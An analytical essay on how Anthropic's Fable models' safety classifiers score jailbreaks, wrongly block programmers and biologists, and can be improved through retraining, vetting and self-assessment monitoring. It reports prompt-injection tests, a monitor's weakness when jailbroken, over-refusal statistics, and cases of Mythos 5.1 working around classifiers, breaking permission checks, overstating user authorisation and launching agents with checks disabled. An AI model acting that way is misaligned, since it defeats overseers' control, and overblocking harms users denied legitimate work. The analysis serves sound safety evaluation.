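The reviewers add up the four scores, and the total gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

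Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. On a logarithmic scale like this, adding scores is the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. That makes sense here because the harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much it helps multiplied by how widely it works and how many people can use it.

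Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, including that an output is alarming by itself (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), that the developer has no quick fix, or that the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another one. This rule stops a company from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one. It offers less protection if the company also chooses the four scores, since a reviewer can be lenient when choosing them.

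The same jailbreak can still get a lower severity level if it is assessed later. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021 would get a more serious rating than one that finds it today. Today's would be rated CJS-0, because public tools can now find the flaw too and the jailbreak adds no capability.

Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools is sensible because it directs attention to those that change what attackers can do. It works less well when several companies' models have the same ability and safeguards block it. Suppose one jailbreak gets Anthropic's model to write an exploit that no public tool can write, and another gets OpenAI's model to write the same exploit. If each company counts the other's model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero, even though attackers have gained a new ability. The draft would need to specify whether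 a competitor's model counts with its safeguards working or without them.

The discoverability axis has a weakness too. A technique can score zero because a trusted reporter has kept it secret, but others may have found it as well. The score could also rise suddenly if somebody publishes the technique after the developer has given it low priority.

Anthropic says other models could match everything that Amazon's technique got out of Fable 5, so the draft scale would presumably rate the technique CJS-0. Yet the technique led to the withdrawal of two models. Either that response was far out of proportion or the US government saw a risk that the scale leaves out. A common scale will settle such disagreements only if governments accept how it measures capability gain.

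Trajectory Labs' four exploits would also get a low rating because each worked on one task, needed a lot of manual effort and came from testers under contract. Whether they rate CJS-0 or higher again depends on what the weaker model could have done alone.

Anthropic invited criticism of the draft and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. By September it was using the four axes itself. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use, on a model that greatly increases attackers' abilities. Finding no critical jailbreak is a weaker claim than finding no universal one, because a universal jailbreak that took experts months to find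 might not be critical. The card gives no CJS level for any of Trajectory Labs' 11 findings, although a common standard would have been most useful for those cases.

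## What do false positives cost people who write and debug code?

The classifiers that frustrated Anthropic's paid attackers also block programmers doing legitimate work. At Fable 5's launch, correct and wrongful blocks together affected less than 5% of sessions on average, so wrongful blocks alone were also below 5%. Many of the wrongful blocks were probably in biology, where Anthropic expected "a high number of false positives in the near term".

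This average is probably much too low for a programmer whose work touches on security, because it includes people who use the model to plan holidays or edit contracts. Suppose nine sessions in ten never come near a sensitive subject and trigger the safeguards 0.5% of the time. The remaining tenth would have to trigger them 45.5% of the time to bring the average up to 5%. These proportions are invented, but Anthropic warns on its help page that people who use Fable models for cybersecurity "should expect high fallback rates". The warning still covers Fable 5.2.

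Counting by session also ignores how bad each session was, since one brief interruption counts the same as thirty.

### Complaints from June

Customers' bug reports after the launch show what kinds of work set off the classifiers, but not how often false positives occur. A news story, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes a report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the user had typed only "hello!" and the agent hadn't read any files or run any tools. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, so the cause may have been stored memory or the agent's own instructions, but a user would have trouble finding out. Another customer couldn't get help with the résumé of an application security architect.

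According to it-daily, developers reported that Fable 5 wouldn't even scan source code for unused lines without first switching to Opus. People who write low-level programs in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, along with those who use Win32, the basic programming interface of Windows. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a prompt or a project file could set off a block. In Rust, "unsafe" is a keyword for code whose memory use the compiler doesn't fully check. A hook is a place in a program where another program can add its own steps. Both are routine in programs unrelated to attacks.

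Security researchers made a similar complaint. Developpez, a French site for programmers, reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* that simple tasks such as code analysis kept setting off the filters, which the researchers described as reacting to keywords. The classifiers can behave much like keyword filters even though they don't work from a list of words. Many exploits target low-level code, so a classifier trained on too few harmless device drivers may give a high score to vocabulary that drivers and exploits share.

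The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic designed the classifier to block offensive work in general, including reconnaissance and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others). A system administrator's script that lists the machines on a network and logs in to each one looks rather similar.

People file bug reports when something goes wrong, so these cases don't show what a typical session is like. Still, a search for unused lines is benign on any reading of Anthropic's policy, and blocking one is a clear error. Anthropic acknowledged the complaints and cited them as a sign of its safeguards' strength, writing that the safeguards were "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad". That is a poor argument, because a classifier can block a greeting and still miss an attack.

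*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a more systematic test by an anonymous tester, who gave Fable 5 a set of 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test, through Claude Code, each in its own session. The safeguards blocked 43 questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The 36% mostly reflects the choice of questions, since all 43 blocked questions were among the 60 about biology, chemistry, medicine or virology. The safeguards blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes.

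The classifiers blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security. With so few questions, the true block rate could be as high as 18%, but the contrast with biology is large. It suggests that a student can usually ask Fable 5 how an attack works in general, and that programmers begin to have trouble when their requests involve actual code.

### After the June classifier

Fable 5 returned with a classifier that flags routine coding and debugging more often than before. Anthropic didn't say how much more often, so the launch figure of 5% may not hold for July.

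*Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* ("Expected a breakthrough, got censorship"; Antipov, 2026) reported on 4 July that the updated model was blocking programmers' requests even when there was no real threat. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), says many people decided that the model itself had got worse. An outside benchmarking group, BridgeBench, then reran its tests and traced the drop to the classifier, which was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This supports users' impression that they were getting worse answers, but it doesn't establish how many of the handovers were mistakes, or how many the old classifier would have made too.

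### Anthropic's test of defensive coding

The best evidence on programmers' own work comes from a test in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model pick out purely defensive sessions, including secure coding, patching already identified flaws, and responding to break-ins. Anthropic compared how much of this work each model's safeguards blocked. All of it falls in the policy's benign category, so every block counts as a false positive.

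Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, as one would expect from the wider safety margin Anthropic chose for its stronger models.

Real traffic has a big advantage over invented prompts, which tend to be shorter and tidier than what people paste into a coding agent. But the sample probably leaves out some of the worst cases. It contains only cybersecurity traffic, so it wouldn't include a search for unused lines of code in a word processor. It also contains only sessions that were defensive throughout. If a maintainer fixes a flaw and then writes a small exploit to confirm the fix works, the policy puts the exploit in a different category, and the whole session may be left out.

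The traffic also came from people using Opus models, which have their own cyber safeguards. Someone whose work kept triggering those safeguards may have given up before Anthropic took its sample. An Opus model also wrote the answers in these sessions, and Fable 5.1 might have worked longer on the same task or examined the code more deeply, producing more text that could trigger its classifier.

The language model that sorted the sessions will have made mistakes too, and even a few could change the result a lot. Suppose a classifier blocks 2% of truly defensive sessions and 95% of the others. If 1% of the sessions in the test aren't actually defensive, the measured rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 95%, or about 2.9%, nearly 50% above the true rate. It is harder to notice when defensive sessions are wrongly excluded. If the sorting model and the classifier tend to flag the same kinds of code, the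 sorting model will remove the sessions that the classifier would have blocked, and the measured rate will be too low.

Anthropic plots the block rates in a chart but doesn't say in its description of the test how many sessions it ran, so a reader can't work out a margin of error. Most of these problems affect all the models similarly, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates. Programmers could reasonably conclude in September that Fable 5.1 would interrupt them less than Fable 5 had.

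### Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's models

Newer figures for Fable 5.2 count blocks of every kind. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic agent product. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Since Anthropic had already promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer interventions with Fable 5.1, programmers are probably much better off than in the summer.

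These percentages also give a rough idea of where the remaining blocks were. If cybersecurity and biology accounted for nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks, and x is the share in cybersecurity, then:

- 0.60x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.55
- x = 0.75

About three-quarters of the blocks would have been in cybersecurity. Anthropic rounded its figures, and other classifiers add some blocks, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. The cyber classifier still seems to have been the main source of interruptions by the autumn.

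A fall in blocks doesn't necessarily mean the classifier has improved. Some of the fall could come from letting more misuse through, although Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Blocks would also have fallen if the people Fable 5.1 blocked most had moved their security work to another model.

OpenAI gave no false-positive rate for GPT-5.6 to compare with these figures. False positives can do more harm with GPT-5.6, though, because repeated flags on one developer's traffic can temporarily cut off a whole organisation, while a Fable user gets a weaker answer.

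### How small error rates add up

A coding agent calls the model again each time it reads a file or runs a command, so even a low false-positive rate adds up over a session. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls, a session of 200 independent harmless calls has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If five such agents work on parts of one job, and any false alarm stops the whole job, the chance of a stop rises to 63%.

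In practice, errors are correlated across calls, mainly because an agent normally sends the conversation so far with every call. If the agent has read a file that the classifier scores just above the threshold, later calls will include that file too. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable after a fallback may trigger the same safeguard again, because the original request is still part of the conversation.

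False positives also recur across sessions. A test for a known exploit stays in the repository, so it can trigger the classifier again the next day and for everyone else on the team. Stored memory can carry the problem from one project to the next. A security engineer whose notes mention penetration tests might be blocked while working on an unrelated website.

When false positives cluster, the results change considerably. Every row of this hypothetical table assumes that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of all calls and that each session has 200 calls.

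| How the false alarms are spread | Sessions interrupted in the worst-hit repositories | Sessions interrupted overall |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, at 0.1% per call | 18% | 18% |
| 0.91% per call in a tenth of repositories, 0.01% in the rest | 84% | 10% |
| 5% per call in one repository in fifty, none in the rest | Nearly 100% | 2% |

As false alarms become more clustered, the overall figure looks better even though the people affected are worse off. In the last row, a company could truthfully report that its safeguards wrongly interrupt only 2% of sessions, while a few teams could hardly use the model. An average such as "less than 5% of sessions" is compatible with any of these patterns.

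Some evidence suggests that the effects of a different Fable 5 safeguard are clustered in a small share of organisations. This safeguard is meant to prevent people from building rival AI models, and it covers work such as distributed training and some kinds of chip programming. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of what they sent. They probably send more than an average customer, so the true share is likely to be lower, but still far above 0.03%. After Anthropic agreed to make these interventions visible, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "users may experience more false positives" while the company refined the classifiers.

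### Weaker answers and broken runs

How much a fallback hurts depends on the task. Opus 4.8 will usually do as well as Fable on a simple function, but much worse on hard problems. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives the system card's scores for FrontierCode Diamond, a difficult coding benchmark: 29.3% for Fable 5 and 13.4% for Opus 4.8. A programmer who chose Fable because the problem was hard could lose more than half the chance of solving it.

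One false alarm can also affect later calls, because in the Claude apps the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. In the example of 200 calls with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a user who never switched back would get the weaker model for about 9% of calls on average. The notice of the switch is therefore very important, but it's easy to miss in an unattended session.

False positives can also disrupt automated runs. Unless a developer has set up a fallback, Anthropic's API answers a blocked request with status code 200, the usual web code for success, and a field that gives the reason for stopping. A program that checks only for error codes could mistake the blocked request for a completed one and continue with no output. For the tester who used the MMLU questions, Claude Code instead returned an error, with a message that the request appeared to violate the usage policy.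 The tester warned that one such error in a subordinate agent can stop the session that launched it.

Anthropic doesn't charge for a request that its cyber classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It does charge when a classifier for biology, distillation or AI development blocks a request at that point, because charging makes coordinated attacks more expensive and because its false-positive rates are lowest in those categories. This implies that, as of September, the cyber classifier still had a higher false-positive rate than those three. If a classifier in any category blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays for the unfinished answer and for the replacement from Opus, with a credit for part of the extra cost. The bill probably matters much less than the time a programmer spends finding out what went wrong.

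### Lost benchmark points

Benchmarks offer an unusual way to measure the harm from false positives, because Anthropic sells the same model with and without the strictest safeguards. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 long tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance. Mythos 5.1, the version without the strictest safeguards, scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1, the version with them, scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

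The gap of 5.1 percentage points equals three to four of the 66 tasks. As paddo points out, none of the listed subjects is cybersecurity, so these interventions look like false positives on demanding technical work. The blogger is a little too confident in calling the gap real on the grounds that each score has a standard error of only about two points. If the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and a gap of 5.1 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A better reason to believe the gap is real is that Anthropic could see which tasks its safeguards had interrupted.

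Anthropic's wording also implies that the test used an older classifier than the one the company released, so customers in September probably lost less than five points. Fable 5.1 was a good purchase even at the lower score, since Opus 5 reached 52.3% and, according to Vellum, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 37.3%.

Testers disagree on how to count an interrupted task. Suppose a model alone would solve 60% of tasks, its fallback would solve 40%, and the classifier interrupts one task in ten, regardless of difficulty.

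| What the tester does with interrupted tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 60% |
| Counts the fallback's answer | 58% |
| Counts them as failures | 54% |

Testers differ in how they score tasks that a classifier interrupts. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 together with its Opus 4.8 fallback. Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero for interrupted tasks on the OSWorld and AutomationBench benchmarks. Anthropic reported no score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled binary, because the task sets off the cyber classifier.

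The fallback's score is usually the most useful to a buyer, because it's closest to what a customer gets in the Claude apps. The score with zeros is more realistic for an API customer who hasn't set up a fallback. But no benchmark average will help much if a team's repository sets off the classifier every day.

### What defenders lose

Until the Cyber Verification Program covered the Mythos models, defenders who wanted fewer blocks had to use Opus 5. Joining the programme may not have helped everyone. One Hacker News user who claimed to be in it said that Fable remained unusable for detection engineering, which means writing the rules that alert a company to an attack. This is a single anecdote, but detection rules have to describe attacks in detail, so a classifier could plausibly have trouble with them.

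The situation had improved by November. The programme had expanded, and organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 itself. False positives now mainly affect people without an organisation's backing, such as students and volunteers who maintain open-source software. They can still search their own source code for flaws, but the classifiers may block them when they try to confirm what they have found.

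A fallback can also make a programmer's own system less safe. Coding agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page for the agent to follow. paddo quotes tests from the Fable 5.1 system card in which Anthropic left the production safeguards on. In one, an automated attacker from Gray Swan tried to hijack the model during coding tasks, and Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests as a fallback. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. With a stronger attacker, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, not on the other 2,826, which Fable 5.1 answered.

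These were attacks, so the high fallback rates don't show how often ordinary programming triggers a fallback. The comparison between the models isn't quite fair, because the classifier removed the requests that looked most like attacks and left Fable 5.1 with an easier set. But a programmer whose harmless session falls back by mistake gets a model with weaker defences against hidden instructions, probably without realising it.

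### When the model itself refuses

Sometimes the model itself, rather than a classifier, wrongly refuses a programmer's request. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the production classifiers to measure the model's own refusals. It reports that the model refused 0% of benign prompts on sensitive subjects sent through the API, and 0.34% when the standing instructions from Claude.ai were added. The prompts were single messages spread over 16 policy areas, so they are a poor substitute for a long debugging session. Still, if the model almost never refuses harmless requests by itself, most of the wrongful blocks that programmers meet on Fable 5.1 probably come from the classifiers.

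The classifiers on Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model, blocked less defensive coding than those on Fable 5.1. But the model itself refused 0.59% of the benign prompts through the API and 1.54% on Claude.ai, the highest rates in Anthropic's comparison. Someone who switches from Fable 5.1 to Sonnet 5 to avoid the classifier may therefore get more refusals from the model itself.

People using the Claude apps can usually tell an over-refusal from a classifier block, because the answer's label shows a different model only after a block.

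The two kinds of safeguard can also interfere with each other. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaves slightly worse on alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 does alone, because the classifiers send some requests to weaker models that answer them, when Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

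## How can wrongful blocks be reduced without missing more misuse?

A developer can reduce wrongful blocks at once by raising the classifier's threshold, but then more misuse gets through. Avoiding that trade takes a classifier that separates harmful requests from benign ones more clearly. These invented scores show the difference:

| Request | Correct decision | Old classifier | Improved classifier |
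|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a failing test | Allow | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Patch a known flaw | Allow | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Write a device driver | Allow | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Copy out a stolen database | Block | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Write a program that steals passwords | Block | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Write ransomware | Block | 0.95 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the old classifier blocks all three harmful requests, but also two benign ones, the patch and the driver. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lets those two through but misses the stolen database. No threshold gets all six requests right, because the benign driver request scores higher than the harmful database request. With the improved classifier, any threshold between 0.30 and 0.75 gets all six right.

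The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose the scores of benign and harmful requests each form a bell curve of the same width. Let d be the distance between the two averages and t the distance from the benign average to the threshold, both in standard deviations. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, then:

- Recall = Φ(d − t)
- False-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

If d is 4, a threshold that catches 99% of harmful requests also blocks 4.7% of benign ones. Raising the threshold until it blocks only 0.37% of benign requests lowers the share of harmful requests caught to about 91%. If retraining increases d to 5, the classifier can catch 99% of harmful requests while blocking only 0.37% of benign ones.

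### Narrowing the policy

Developers can also reduce blocks by allowing more kinds of requests. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1 and changed the classifier at the same time, so its best-known figure is hard to interpret.

Sources describe the 60% figure in two ways. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, gives both versions and quotes Anthropic's promise to Claude Code users that they will see fewer interventions.

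Every intervention is either a false positive or a block that Anthropic intended. If false positives and total interventions both fell by 60%, intended blocks must also have fallen by 60%, unless there were hardly any to begin with. Intended blocks can fall because Anthropic now allows some work it used to block, because fewer people ask for such work, or because the classifier misses more of it. Anthropic did allow more work, since Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities.

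How much this contributed makes a big difference to programmers. Both of these invented cases start with 100 interventions and end with 40.

| What set off the block | Mostly a policy change | Mostly a better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Searching source code for flaws | 50 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
| Benign work, such as debugging | 30 → 20 | 70 → 20 |
| High-risk or prohibited work | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 |
| All interventions | 100 → 40 | 100 → 40 |

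Wrongful blocks on benign work fall by a third in the middle column and by 71% in the last. If Anthropic judged the old blocks by the new policy, the 50 blocked searches would also count as false positives, and the middle column would show a 75% fall, from 80 to 20.

Some of the improvement was real, because Fable 5.1 also blocked significantly less of the defensive coding that Anthropic's policy had always allowed. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown showing how much of the improvement was real.

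The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. In its system card, Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch", whereas Kelly describes the 60% as relative to Fable 5's previous safeguards, which could be the stricter ones from July. If the July classifier intervened 50% more often than the launch version, a 60% cut from July would leave interventions only 40% below their June launch level.

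Narrowing the policy can let through misuse that recall doesn't measure, because a request the policy allows doesn't count as a miss, even when an attacker sent it. Under the policy that Anthropic published in July, helping someone find a flaw that only a very strong model could find was high-risk. Since September, the same help has been allowed if the person has the source code. The change may well be right, but showing that requires tests of what attackers gain from it.

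### Retraining the classifier

Anthropic described a retraining in more detail on 7 August 2026, when it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the plain-language policy used to build its training examples, and described benign uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments on the changes. They then built new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

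Anthropic reports that, in its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products after a classifier update. That figure counts every switch to a weaker model, mistaken or not, and Anthropic gives no recall figure from before or after the update. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them on harmful or dual-use requests, and the new one causes 150, an 85% fall. The new classifier might still catch all 100 of those requests and make 50 mistakes, or it might catch only 80 and make 70.

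Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary between blocked and allowed requests moving towards the harmful end, as it would with a higher threshold. The company says the classifier also became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and both changes probably happened. The launch classifier was so broad that it blocked a school question about natural selection in giraffes, and a developer can stop blocking questions like that without helping anyone build a weapon.

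The remaining errors will be harder to remove because legitimate biology research can resemble misuse. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The update mostly benefited patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

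In September, Axios listed an 85% reduction among the changes that came with Fable 5.1. This was probably the August reduction rather than a further one, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Fable 5.2 then cut biology blocks by about another 40% in early testing. If the two reductions compound, biology blocks in November were at about 9% of their June level.

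Better labels can also improve a classifier. Alfano and colleagues set their probe for Reflection AI to flag about 5% of harmless sessions. It flagged 0.80% of the steps in those sessions, but 21.0% of the steps labelled benign in harmful sessions. The researchers read some of these flagged steps, and many appeared to contain harm that the labelling model had missed, so some apparent false positives were correct flags. Training on such labels would teach a probe to ignore real misuse.

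Their results also show how late flags can come, which recall does not measure. In the harmful sessions that the probe flagged, its first flag came before the first harmful step in 279 cases, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. The agent had therefore already completed a harmful step in about 30% of these sessions. Raising the threshold to block fewer programmers wrongly would delay some flags further, even in sessions that the probe eventually caught.

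### Looser safeguards for vetted users

Even a well-trained classifier can't tell whether a penetration tester has permission. For that, the developer has to know something about the customer.

Anthropic vets people separately for each field. Its Cyber Verification Program covers security work, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is only for cyber defenders.

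The companies need different arrangements partly because their models refuse different things. Anthropic can relax the classifiers for vetted users. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses nearly all advanced attack work even without system-level safeguards, so OpenAI had to train a separate model for the people it trusted most. Training a separate model takes more work, but someone who gets past the classifiers on OpenAI's general model still faces the model's own refusals.

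OpenAI's ban on data theft and malware clearly applies to approved customers too, but it's less clear what a vetted Anthropic customer still can't do. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic says its classifiers block prohibited uses, and also block high-risk dual-use work "at general access". This implies verified customers can get help writing exploits but not, for example, rehearsing data theft. Yet Anthropic also says its capability tests, which it ran with all safeguards off, reflect what people with cyber access to Mythos 5.1 can get.

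Exempting vetted customers can remove many blocks at once. If 2% of customers do security work and account for 40% of all interventions, exempting them removes those interventions without changing the classifier. But nothing then blocks a malicious person who passes the vetting. The gap in Anthropic's biology safeguards that Constantin reported was an accident, not a trusted-access programme, but it shows how much depends on the vetting. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 contractors had been malicious, five malicious people would have had unfiltered access.

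Programmers who don't work in security gain very little from these vetting programmes. Someone who writes device drivers may trigger a cyber classifier every day, but has no security job to verify and may not think of applying. An independent researcher may be skilled and need access, but have no employer to confirm this. Vetting mostly removes blocks that were correct under the general policy, so the people with the clearest false positives still depend on a better classifier.

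Anthropic has also tried giving defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer a model directly. A product that returns only a patch or a security alert gives users much less opportunity to do that. Claude Security works this way and is open to all enterprise customers, so a company doesn't have to prove that it employs security professionals.

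But a product with fixed outputs can't answer the follow-up questions that make a chat model useful. A customer who scans someone else's code could also still learn from the patches roughly where its flaws are.

### Checking the conversation afterwards

A check that runs after the model answers can't interrupt anybody's work. If it catches misuse reliably, the developer can use a more lenient classifier during the conversation, at least for misuse that takes many requests.

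In October 2026 Anthropic published *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method called self-assessment that the company had used since June. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, then adds a one-sentence explanation. The model has already processed the conversation and still holds the results in memory, so the only extra computation is for the short instruction and a few words of output.

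On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier had marked high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, a language model working from written instructions. If that classifier finds only 90% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches none of the rest, the true recall is about 70%. But self-assessment probably sometimes catches harm that the other classifier misses, since Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. The comparison would count those catches as false positives.

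A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would find 780 of them and flag almost 10,000 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. That is tolerable for a queue that reviewers sort by priority, especially since the method does much better on the cases that matter most. Self-assessment has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers, which could reduce wrongful blocks more directly.

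O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on a model to report on itself. If a jailbreak has persuaded Claude to help with something harmful, Claude reads the same text again when it judges the conversation. O'Shei accepts that a large model understands context better than a small filter and expects companies to keep both.

This is a good objection, and some of Anthropic's other findings support it. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the company found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broke permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with a few in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. They didn't involve self-assessment, but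 a model that occasionally overstates its permission shouldn't be the only judge of whether a task is allowed.

A separate classifier isn't fully independent either, since it reads the same conversation. But its developers trained it only to score text, so it has no other task to complete. The useful test would be to run each method on conversations in which a jailbreak is known to have worked and compare how many each one flags.

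### Who keeps the conversations?

Reviewers can investigate a flag only if the conversation is still available. Anthropic therefore required that Fable 5 data be kept for 30 days, even for business customers who were used to having it store nothing.

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the stated purposes of retaining data were to catch new attacks, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests, and to reduce false positives. Retention helps reduce false positives because an engineer has to read a harmless session to find out why a classifier blocked it. A company that deletes everything immediately can learn only from customers who complain.

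The 30-day retention rule reduces confidentiality. A hospital or a bank, for example, may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their data. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) listed the rule as one of four good reasons to often choose another model. Forrester noted that a White House executive order on sharing models with the government also used a 30-day period, which put safety monitoring and possible government visibility uncomfortably close together. But the order concerns unreleased models, not customers' conversations, so the matching number is weak evidence of any connection.

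The security company Contrast Security reports that Anthropic logs every time a person looks at the data, deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and doesn't train models on it. The last commitment is slightly at odds with the aim of reducing false positives, since retraining is the obvious way to do that. Anthropic could honor both by using the data only to test classifiers and find the causes of errors.

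Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention, along with price and safeguards, among the customer complaints the company was trying to address. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps conversations in cloud storage that the customer controls. The company describes this as equivalent to retaining nothing, which is true of its own computers, but the data still exists in the customer's storage.

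The system entered public beta in November. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that it helps customers notice misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in their own cloud. This should work well when an employee or an intruder misuses a company's account, because the company wants to know. It probably works less well when the company itself is misusing the model. Anthropic may also find it harder to study false positives in conversations it doesn't store, and it most needs to understand the false positives that affect businesses with sensitive code.

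### Hidden safeguards

Anthropic briefly planned to hide its safeguard against building rival frontier models, partly to keep false positives down. The safeguard would have made Fable 5 less effective by, for example, altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations.

Anthropic reasoned that visible blocks help attackers learn what gets through, so the developer has to block a wide range of requests related to the forbidden subject. A hidden safeguard reveals much less to attackers, so the developer can apply it more narrowly.

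The company later reversed the decision, calling it "the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. It knowingly accepted more wrongful blocks, at least until it could improve the classifiers, so that it could tell people when they were blocked.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post written the day after the launch, sets out the critics' case. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so Anthropic would lose both the information it needs to fix the classifier and much of the pressure to do so. It could also widen the safeguard without anyone outside noticing. The boundary was vague enough that the author's friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their own work counted as frontier development, and they were reluctant to use Fable at all.

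The post also objects to Anthropic's power to decide which research its best model will help with, especially when the restriction slows down its competitors. That objection would apply equally to a visible block. Secrecy made the problem worse because Anthropic's launch post listed the other classifiers and promised to tell users whenever one of them acted, but left out this safeguard. Anthropic disclosed it in the 319-page system card.

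Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought Anthropic had a legitimate reason to restrict this work but had badly underestimated the harm doubt would cause. He argued that a hidden safeguard affecting 0.03% of queries could leave people worrying about 3% of them, which would be far worse than visibly switching to a weaker model on 0.3%.

His numbers are only illustrative, but they help to locate the disagreement. Let h be the cost of a worse answer and w the cost of wondering whether an answer is worse:

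- Hidden: 0.03h + 3w
- Visible: 0.3h

The hidden safeguard is better only if w is less than 0.09h, meaning that a doubtful answer does less than a tenth as much harm as a bad one. That might be true for a casual question, but a doubtful answer does far more harm to a researcher who has to repeat an experiment because the model might have sabotaged it.

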